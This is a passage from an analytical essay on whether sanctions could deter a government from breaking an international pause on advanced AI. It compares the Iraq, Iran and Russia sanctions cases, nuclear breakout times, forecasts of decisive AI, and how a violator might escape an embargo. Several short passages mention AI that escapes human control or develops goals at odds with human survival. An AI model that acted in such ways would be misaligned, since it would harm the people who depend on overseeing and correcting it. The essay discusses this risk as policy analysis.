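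Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, tried to estimate how the political pressure from an oil boycott changes over time. They used vector autoregression, a statistical method in which each variable depends on the past values of all the others, to account for feedback between oil income, imports, investment and politics. In their models, losing oil and gas income cut government spending, imports, investment and national income, and moved Iran towards democracy on two standard indices. But the political effect was statistically significant only in the first two years, and after six or seven years it had turned negative because the economy had adjusted.

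If that pattern holds, a violator that survives the first two years is closer to the threshold and faces falling pressure. The interim deal, at 23 months, seems to fit. But the indices measure things like political competition and participation, and a government can give up a nuclear programme without becoming more democratic. The paper also sets out to explain why most successes come in the first two years, although in van Bergeijk's earlier work with van Marrewijk more than half took two years or longer. The result gives good reason to expect pressure to fade as the target adjusts, but it is weak evidence for a two-year deadline.

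### Why negotiators chose a year

Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from permitted activity to a forbidden capability once it decides to. For Iran, that capability was enough fissile material for one bomb, so breakout time didn't include the work of turning the material into a weapon. In 2015 the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the nuclear deal would lengthen it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

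Officials could calculate this because the quantities were physical. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary during the negotiations, explains that the estimate depends on the number and type of centrifuges and on the uranium available to feed them. A rough version of the sum is

breakout time ≈ enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year).

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal left Iran with about 5,000 basic centrifuges enriching uranium, each doing a little under one unit a year, so they would need slightly more than a year. Before the deal, nearly twice as many were running, and Iran had a large stock of low-enriched uranium on which about 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade was already done. By the same calculation, Iran would then have needed a little over two months.

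In October 2014 John Kerry, the secretary of state, gave the official reason for choosing a year, saying that a minimum of a year "gives us the opportunity to respond". *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) quotes him and traces the first prominent mention of the figure to Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the White House's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore had said that a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility, a military standard unrelated to how fast sanctions work.

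In March 2015 a reporter asked a senior American official why the breakout time was a year and not nine months or 15. The official said it was hard to remember, then cited "very complicated calculations" in a secret model. The exchange appears in PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a hostile opinion piece. The calculations may have been excellent, but outsiders could not check whether they allowed any time for sanctions to take effect.

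Critics thought a year was too short for new sanctions to change Iran's mind. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Derasat, explains where the time would go. American agencies might need months to conclude that Iran had cheated. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might then spend months more arguing with Iran over access, and the Security Council would need at least a few months after that. If each stage took three months, sanctions would have only three months left to work. The article adds that Iran would probably cheat in small steps, none alarming enough to unite a coalition.

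Chin and Lincy conclude that a one-year standard has to rely on the threat of force. They cite the physicist Robert Goldston, who argued that no financial sanctions would change the course of a government that had openly decided to build a bomb. That seems right, but sanctions might still influence a government that hasn't yet decided.

Iran's behaviour is some evidence that sanctions might deter a violator even when they would take effect too late to stop it. In 2013 Iran needed two or three months to make the material for a bomb, far less than any plausible sanctions delay, yet it chose to negotiate. By 2024, American officials put the figure at one or two weeks, and Iran still hadn't tried to build one. If only timing mattered, it should have gone ahead both times. Fear of an American or Israeli attack is one likely reason that it didn't, and Iran has always denied wanting a bomb at all.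 But it also had little reason to think that a bomb would bring its oil customers back.

### The 2025 snapback

The 2015 Iran deal included a snapback, a procedure for restoring suspended UN sanctions. Once a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

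Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, after the full period the text allowed. The three governments had taken far longer to decide to start it. Iran first exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, after the American withdrawal, so more than six years passed between the breach and the penalty. The governments acted when their power to do so was about to expire, in October 2025.

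The UN sanctions on Iran were restored on paper, but without a working system for enforcing them. Russia and China maintained that the measures no longer existed. By August 2026 the Security Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who should lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, but the committee responsible for the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

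Later that month the United States asked the Council to extend independent monitoring of the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The vote ended the monitors' mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The snapback had allowed the sanctions to return without facing a veto, but members could still veto the monitoring. By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

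War also makes the economic results hard to interpret, because the United States and Iran were fighting less than six months after the snapback. On 14 June 2026, after more than three months of war, they signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). The dispute over whether the UN sanctions were in force then made them harder to lift, since it was unclear which legal channel could give Iran the relief it wanted, and a violator that doubts it will get relief has less reason to stop.

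The 60 days ran out in August, and contacts over ending the war were still going on in November, according to The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026). At the end of that month, an Iranian-owned bank in London collapsed under sanctions pressure. *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?* (Gornall, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that further hardship might lead Iran to cause more disruption in the region instead of compromising. Fourteen months after the snapback, the sanctions were still doing harm, but nobody could tell how much of the harm came from them and how much from the war.

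### Russia: a large economy that prepared

Russia is the closest of the three to a violator the size of the United States or China, though its economy is much smaller than either of theirs. After the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, it built up more than $600 billion in reserves and set up its own systems for card payments and bank messages. Western governments threatened severe sanctions in the months before the full invasion of Ukraine, but Russia still invaded on 24 February 2022.

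Within four days of the invasion, the senders had frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. The rouble lost about a third of its value in two weeks. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20% and restricted the movement of money abroad, and by the end of April the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. The year-on-year fall in output was largest in the spring and summer of 2022. In April, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. According to later official figures, it shrank by less than 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years.

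Growth figures overstate the economic health of a country at war, because a tank counts as output even if it is destroyed a week later. Russia's economy did eventually show strain. By October 2024 the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21% to contain inflation, and growth slowed to around 1% in 2025. The sanctions had not ended the war in its first three years, and they were still in force in 2026, when Kilcrease counted Russia among the major economies under American sanctions.

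The senders could freeze the reserves overnight because they held the accounts. They were much slower to stop buying Russian energy, which they needed. The European Union's ban on seaborne crude oil took effect only in December 2022, more than nine months into the war, and high prices meanwhile brought Russia record export earnings. A coalition facing the United States or China would depend on the violator for far more than oil, and would be tempted to leave the restrictions that hurt its own members most until last.

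Russia's preparations didn't protect it from the freeze. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined a freeze on the central bank's reserves. So the quickest and largest penalty probably did nothing to deter the invasion, because the people who decided to invade did not expect it. Senders who want to deter an AI violator have to reveal at least some of what they would do, even though that gives the violator time to move its money.

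Russia's leaders also seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days or weeks, well before sanctions could do lasting harm. If so, they reasoned much like the AI violator in the opening example, and their forecast was badly wrong. They then faced years of costs that a quick victory might have cut short. Any government that plans to reach its goal before sanctions hurt should consider what it would face if it took longer than expected.

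### What the episodes change in the estimate

The dates below start from when each offence became known, because some offences began earlier. Iran has two columns, one for the oil and banking measures and one for the snapback.

| | Iraq | Iran, oil and banks | Iran, snapback | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence known | 2 Aug 1990 | Aug 2002 | July 2019 | 24 Feb 2022 |
| Heavy or restored sanctions | 6 Aug 1990 | Dec 2011 to July 2012 | 27 Sept 2025 | By 28 Feb 2022 |
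| First clear damage | By Nov 1990 | During 2012 | Hard to separate from war | Within days |
| Worst point | Forecast for spring or summer 1991 | Currency crisis, Oct 2012 | Unknown | Spring and summer 2022, with new strain from 2024 |
| Target's response | Rationing and a secret bomb project | Interim deal, Nov 2013 | War, then talks | Capital controls and a war economy |
| End of the wait | War, Jan 1991 | Final deal, July 2015 | War by March 2026 | None in the first three years |

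The time from offence to heavy sanctions ranges from four days to more than nine years. The two short cases were invasions, which everyone could see, while the long ones were breaches of nuclear rules, which happened in steps and were open to dispute. A secret violation of an AI agreement would be more like Iran's case, so the invented table's 18 months for the first four stages may be too short. If a violator openly walks out of the agreement, an analyst could cut those stages to a few weeks. The last two stages then take about 20 months on average and four months at the shortest, and Iraq's case suggests that a nearly total embargo could bring them close to that minimum.

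The invented table has no row for the senders' patience, and Iraq shows that it needs one. The coalition might have had to wait a year or more for sanctions to work, but it attacked after five months. Senders who believed that a violator was close to decisive AI would probably be even less patient. The violator has to consider that it may be attacked long before the economic damage peaks.

The nuclear cases have a serious weakness as guides to AI, though, because a bomb does not free a government from the effects of sanctions. It may protect the government from invasion, as North Korea's perhaps does, but it can't supply spare parts or oil. Iran's restraint when it was weeks from having enough uranium for a bomb is therefore weak evidence of how a government would act if it expected its AI to make trade unnecessary or resistance futile.

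The other difficulty is measuring how close a violator is to its goal. Inspectors could tell how far Iran was from a bomb's worth of uranium because physics fixes the amount of enrichment required and they could see the machines. They can count chips too, if the violator hasn't hidden them. But nobody knows how many chips it takes to reach decisive AI, and better software can reduce the number without anyone outside the project noticing. Negotiators who wrote a one-year breakout time into an AI agreement would be relying on a forecast, and the violator's own forecast might be very different.

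## Estimating when the violator expects decisive AI

Leaders decide whether to break an agreement based on their own forecast of when decisive AI will arrive. A government that mistakenly expects it in two years is therefore as hard to deter as one that is correct, at least until the two years are up. By then the mistaken government has lost two years of trade and has no decisive AI, so it might give in. But it might also decide each year that it needs just one more, in which case the sanctions would never stop it.

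The opposite mistake helps the senders. A government that could reach the threshold in two years but believes it needs fifteen would expect to suffer the full effects of an embargo, so it might keep an agreement it could have profited from breaking.

Karl Mueller makes a similar point about military attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A state might attack if it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it with a first strike, even if no such strike is possible.

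When people who campaign for a pause warn that superintelligence is a year away, they give governments a reason to sign an agreement, but they may also lead a government that is thinking of cheating to believe it would finish building it before the sanctions hurt.

### Building the estimate

The basic sum is

expected arrival = time from the violator's present position to the threshold at full speed − secret head start,

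with every term as the violator sees it.

Most confusion about timelines comes from not naming the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things people may mean by how long is left, from the first AI with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. A violator might have any of several thresholds in mind. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, defines two of them precisely. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could have the world's best human team instead. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Military superiority is a further threshold, since a state with expert-level AI would still have to turn it into weapons or ways to disable others' weapons.

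A government's choice of threshold depends on how it thinks AI improves. If it expects an automated researcher to build much better AI within months, it may use automated research as the threshold. If it thinks factories and field tests will limit the speed of progress, it would add the years those take to its estimate.

Outsiders can partly see how advanced the violator's AI is now. In the United States, AI already does a good deal of AI research. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Anthropic reported that its Claude model led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that most experts interviewed put China's best models about half a year behind America's, but that nobody has a solid way to measure the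 gap. Under a pause, the violator would start from wherever the pause had stopped everyone, plus anything it had hidden.

"Full speed" means as fast as that state could go with the chips and researchers it would actually have. Most published forecasts are about the leading American companies, which have far more computing power than anyone in China.

The head start is the undisclosed progress that the violator has when the violation begins. It might be a model that the violator finished before the pause and never declared, or one it stole. The AI Futures Project thinks that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the model itself.

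An analyst can easily count a violator's head start twice. Suppose a violator would need 36 months at full speed, but first works slowly and carefully in secret for a year, which saves it six of those months. When others discover the work, it needs another 30 months, or 42 in total from the start of the secret work. If the analyst counts from the start, the sanctions delay also includes the year that detection took, so the comparison is the same as when counting from discovery. But using 30 months and still adding a year for detection makes the sanctions look a year later than they are. Counting from the start of the secret work is more consistent, because that is when the violation began.

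### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The forecasts below all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that would work under human supervision, which is a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher. The target may also be optimistic, because companies want to impress investors. But OpenAI reports that it met its previous target on time, which was a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

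The AI Futures Project expects automated research sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had taken over. The simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

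Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In November, Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of his argument is based on AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because much of the progress comes from persistently trying combinations of known ideas and measuring what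 works.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. The summary of Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts his chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation at 2040. In the conversation itself, he says 10 to 20% over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and data. If it can, ten years of progress might fit into six months, but progress will be far slower if every improvement soon needs more chips or more real-world data. This question matters especially to a violator under a chip embargo, which would be betting that the chips it already had were enough.

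The same episode shows how easily thresholds get mixed up. According to the summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, but in the conversation he says that *fully automated AI research* is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that things will probably accelerate a lot after that.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the forecast that comes closest to describing military superiority. He sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A violator would want an AI that powerful only if it stayed obedient, and Christiano thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

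Forecasts like these can change faster than diplomats can rewrite a treaty. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines hadn't changed much. Less than three months later, they expected automated research in 2027. They now inferred from METR's report a speed-up to which even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance.

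They have also been wrong in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to around 75%. So an estimate of when a government expects decisive AI should carry a date, and anyone relying on it should redo it every few months.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

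None of these forecasters runs a government. Leaders may never have heard of them, or may have heard and not believed them.

The clearest sign that American officials believe AI will be decisive is second-hand. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if China won, because a superintelligent China could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. VandeHei similarly describes American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything. Both accounts describe the stakes without giving a date, and a government can be certain that AI will be decisive but not expect it until 2045.

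President Trump's words are harder to interpret. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If the new term covers ordinary chatbots, an analyst can't infer from it what the president expects. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term, but this is probably just courtesy. In November, the day after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He may have done so because he thinks dangerous AI is close, or because he wanted something to announce.

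China's published plans are mostly about using AI. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan released in March, about five times as many as in the previous one, and computing power has its own chapter. The government aims to spread AI through 90% of the economy by 2030. A leadership that expected decisive AI in 2028 might not care much how many factories used AI in 2030, although it could pursue both decisive AI and wide adoption. China also invests only a fraction of what America does in AI, which would be odd for a government that thought the first to superintelligence would win everything. But China is short of good chips, which may be why it spends less.

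Xi seems afraid of falling behind in AI. In July he warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected this to an old story, told within China, about how missing earlier technological revolutions harmed the country. Those revolutions took decades, so his fear doesn't imply that he expects decisive AI soon.

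In September Beijing dismissed American warnings of extinction from AI as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times. The column argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a news report in the same newspaper from the same week, describes Chinese policymakers who had been preparing for some of the risks the Americans warned about.

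In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. If China's leaders do share that view, the effect on deterrence is unclear. They would be taking rapid self-improvement seriously and so would expect decisive AI sooner, but they would also have a reason not to want that self-improvement.

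Analysts disagree about whether China is racing for superintelligence. Sheehan thinks China's leaders see AI as a way to improve many industries and don't judge each new development by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. Thompson adds that people are becoming less confident in the older view that neither China's government nor its laboratories were devoted to AGI.

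Sheehan and Chorzempa could both be right, because Sheehan is describing the political leadership and Chorzempa the companies. The evidence about Chinese companies is fairly strong. A leaked transcript from May shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, calls self-improving AI a critical path to AGI. Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

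Chinese scientists may also expect a slower route to human-level AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that they tend to imagine it emerging through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans imagine sudden, very rapid progress in software. She suggests that each vision reflects the country's existing resources, since China has factories but too few chips, while America has the chips. If China's leaders share their scientists' view, they could expect human-level AI many years later than Silicon Valley does.

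A government can still adopt a laboratory's forecast. Officials who lack the expertise to judge when decisive AI will arrive have to ask others, and the people who know most about AI run laboratories that want chips and money. A laboratory might also break a pause without telling the national government, perhaps with help from local officials who value it as an employer. The laboratory's forecast would then determine whether the violation started, and the national government would have to decide whether to stop a half-finished project once it found out.

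Public evidence suggests that Beijing wants to avoid falling behind but does not expect decisive AI within a few years. Confidence in this conclusion should be only moderate, because a government that did expect decisive AI that soon would have good reasons not to say so.

### Signs that a government's date has moved closer

A government's behaviour may reveal a change of mind before its speeches do. Nearly every sign has an innocent explanation.

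| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| It stockpiles advanced chips | It fears that suppliers will cut it off |
| It announces a crash budget for AI | It wants jobs and growth, or is copying a rival |
| It builds power stations very quickly | The whole economy needs electricity |
| It takes chips from commercial firms for one state project | Chips are short and the state is rationing them |
| Its leading researchers stop publishing | It is protecting trade secrets from thieves |
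| It guards data centres like military bases | It fears hackers, terrorists or sabotage |
| Its officials begin to discuss an intelligence explosion | They are worried about safety |
| It builds up reserves of fuel, food and foreign currency | It expects a crisis unrelated to AI |

China illustrates the problem with using power stations as evidence. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. That would greatly help an AI project, but China would want the electricity for its factories anyway.

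A sign is strong evidence that a government expects decisive AI soon only if it is much more common among governments that do than among those that don't. Suppose an analyst starts with a 15% chance that a government expects it soon. If 60% of such governments would stockpile chips, but so would 40% of the others, then seeing a stockpile raises the chance only to about 21%. Taking chips away from profitable companies costs more and has fewer ordinary motives. If 30% of governments that expect decisive AI soon would do this, but only 5% of the others would, then seeing it raises the chance from 15% to about 51%.

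The signs tend to occur together, so an analyst can't treat each one as independent evidence. Tighter export controls alone could cause stockpiling, rationing and a larger budget in the same month.

### A worked estimate for Beijing

Suppose a pause had frozen AI at its level of late 2026, and China's leaders were considering whether to break it and build AI that would give them military superiority. If they accepted the AI Futures Project's view, they might expect that American companies at full speed would have roughly an even chance of building top-expert-dominating AI within 14 months. China is six months behind, and having fewer and worse chips might delay it another six. Turning that AI into military superiority might take a further year. The total is 38 months, or 32 if China had already closed the six-month gap by stealing the best American model. The 14 months and the six-month gap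 come from published estimates, and the other figures are guesses. The same reasoning gives 26 months for the United States, which has no gap to close and no shortage of chips.

But China's leaders probably don't hold that view. The table gives three beliefs they might hold, the chance that they hold each, and the probabilities each implies for when China would reach the threshold. The numbers are rough judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

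| Leaders' belief | Chance they hold it | Under 2 years | 2 to 5 years | 5 to 10 years | Over 10 years or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon improve itself very fast | 15% | 30% | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Progress will be gradual | 35% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| AI is one useful technology among many | 50% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Weighted average | | 6% | 15% | 14% | 65% |
| Average if tempted to cheat | | 19% | 31% | 16% | 34% |

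The top row centres on a little over three years, in line with the 38-month sum. The row for gradual progress roughly follows Erdil, whose median for full automation is about 13 years away. The 50% for the belief that AI is one technology among many is based on Sheehan's reading of the leadership and the emphasis of the Five-Year Plan. If that figure were 35% and the chance of the fast-improvement belief were 30% instead of 15%, the weighted chance of an arrival within five years would rise from 21% to 31%.

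The bottom row matters more for judging a threat. A government that sees AI as just another useful technology has little reason to break a pause, so sanctions hardly need to deter it. Suppose the chance of being seriously tempted is 40% for leaders who expect very fast improvement, 10% for those who expect gradual progress and 2% for the rest. Among tempted governments, 57% would then expect very fast improvement, and the average chance of decisive AI arriving within five years rises to 50%. An analyst who used the ordinary average would be too optimistic about sanctions, because most of the governments in that average were never going to cheat.

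Averaging also hides the difference between the analyst's uncertainty and the violator's. If there is a 30% chance that the leaders are *certain* of success within two years, there is a 30% chance that they will be very hard to deter. If the leaders themselves think they have a 30% chance of success within two years, they will expect that they will probably still be under sanctions when the worst damage comes, so the threat may well work. The average is the same in both cases, so an analyst should estimate the threat's effect separately for each belief the leaders might hold and only then combine the results.

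## Asking whether decisive AI would end the penalties

A violator that expects decisive AI in two years still has to consider what will happen after that. Premise 4 assumes that success will end the penalties or make them bearable. The violator could achieve this by using AI to make the goods it used to import, to sell other states something they badly want, or to force the sanctioning states to lift the sanctions.

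All of these take time after the software exists. The estimate for Beijing already includes a year for turning AI into military superiority, so the software exists a year before arrival. An analyst who adds that year again here will overestimate how long the escape takes.

### Making what the embargo cuts off

AI that matched top experts could quickly design replacements for imported parts, but someone would still have to make them. The violator could most easily start with the workers and machines it already has. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* treats AI-directed human labour as the first phase of an industrial explosion, before machines start building more machines. A factory that already makes pumps could perhaps switch to a redesigned pump within months.

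Other replacements need new plants. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Chips are especially hard to replace because no country makes them alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that the United States would have to rediscover the knowledge held by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. In the essay's illustrative case, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third.

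However, the chips the violator already owns would keep working. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The violator would not have enough factories to carry out all the ideas its AI produced.

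*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast AI could expand physical production, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and most of the output went into building more machines, physical production could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. But today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four.

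Binder also says that a two-year head start means four times the production, but that is true only once output doubles every year. While electricity output still takes four years to double, the same head start gives the leader about 1.4 times as much electricity. Binder assumes no new technology, so the real build-up could be faster. It could also be slower, because Binder does not model an embargo, which would cut a violator off from foreign machine tools. An introductory note to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is.

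Penalties might become bearable long before the violator could supply itself. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. One year of that extra growth would more than cover the 2.8% of income that sanctions cost on average. It wouldn't cover the losses from an embargo as harsh as Iraq's, and the violator would still be poorer than if it had both AI and trade.

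### Selling AI to the senders

The violator doesn't have to win over the whole coalition. If a few large economies reopened trade, goods would reach it through them.

Selling access to its AI would require little new construction, because a state with a large AI project already has data centres, though chips serving customers can't do research at the same time. The first sales could come within weeks. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* explains why other governments might be tempted to buy. If the boldest forecasts about AI are right, countries without their own frontier AI would have very little economic or political leverage and might never be able to compete again. A government that believed this might think the embargo would leave it permanently behind.

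It would take longer for other countries to *depend* on the violator's AI. Sytsma's benchmark is the smartphone, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users. Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But buyers of the violator's AI would have to let a state that had just broken a treaty run software inside their banks and hospitals. Under a pause like the one in *AI 2040*, they would also have their own AI as good as top human experts, so they would be paying only for what the violator's AI could do beyond that.

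The violator would also need its customers because, as Forethought notes, most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside any one country. The senders could therefore demand something in return for reopening trade, such as inspections or a share of the technology. Such a partial deal seems more likely than a complete collapse of the embargo.

### Forcing the senders to lift the sanctions

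Cyberattacks need the least construction. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as an area where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A violator with that lead might be able to threaten power grids and payment systems within weeks or months.

Weapons take longer. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that AI might produce brilliant ideas for drone swarms, but argues that people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design decisions and reorganise an army to use the drones.

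Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons would still deter a state that had such AI. To disarm a nuclear rival, the state would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, with no way to test the plan beforehand. The rival could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon also notes that the United States, with its vastly larger economy and arsenal, has had no noticeable success in coercing North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

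This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but a weaker reason to expect an embargo to survive. Fearon thinks a nuclear state can resist coercion on matters important enough to it, because it can threaten to escalate. But if France wouldn't risk nuclear war over its right to refuse to sell machine tools, a violator that could shut down the French electricity grid might get them. In Fearon's account, the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends partly on which side cares more, and a violator might care more about ending the embargo than any single sender cares about keeping it. The senders would care much more if they thought that trade would help the violator dominate them.

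Many senders would also have no nuclear weapons. If the violator were the United States, allies such as Germany and Japan would face the country whose weapons now protect them.

Even a state that is sure to win can suffer losses when it coerces others. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state get its way with negligible losses. A violator with only a decisive advantage might have to risk some of its own cities to prevail. The senders' governments can lift an embargo in a day, but trade resumes only as thousands of private firms decide it is safe.

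### How a small lead could grow in months

The argument that a violator could quickly escape the penalties starts with AI research. Once AI does all of that research, improving the software has the same effect as hiring more researchers, who then improve it further.

The pace of this process depends on a quantity called r, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Suppose r is 1.5 and the AI workforce grows in step with the software's efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the tenth takes about two weeks, and all ten take about a year and a half.

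Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace. A violator's lead over rivals that had paused could be even larger.

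Chan and colleagues are cautious about both conditions. They note that the data on r are limited. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as leading models grow, the available evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. They add that even AI far better than humans might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

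### Why turning a lead into power could take years

On the opposing view, AI is a normal technology. It may eventually change almost everything, as electricity did, but only as fast as firms, armies and governments can reorganise. Electric motors were on sale for decades before factory owners redesigned their buildings around them and got most of the benefit. Meanwhile, rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead tends to shrink.

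Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled staff than like trains or cars, and that a few years of delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether the AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A violator under embargo would also have unusually strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. But a few years matter a great deal for deterrence, because a violator that takes four years to escape the embargo instead of one goes through the worst of it.

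Sytsma's model tries to find out when a lead grows and when it shrinks. It follows the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Without an intelligence explosion, and with enough hardware, the leader pulls away if

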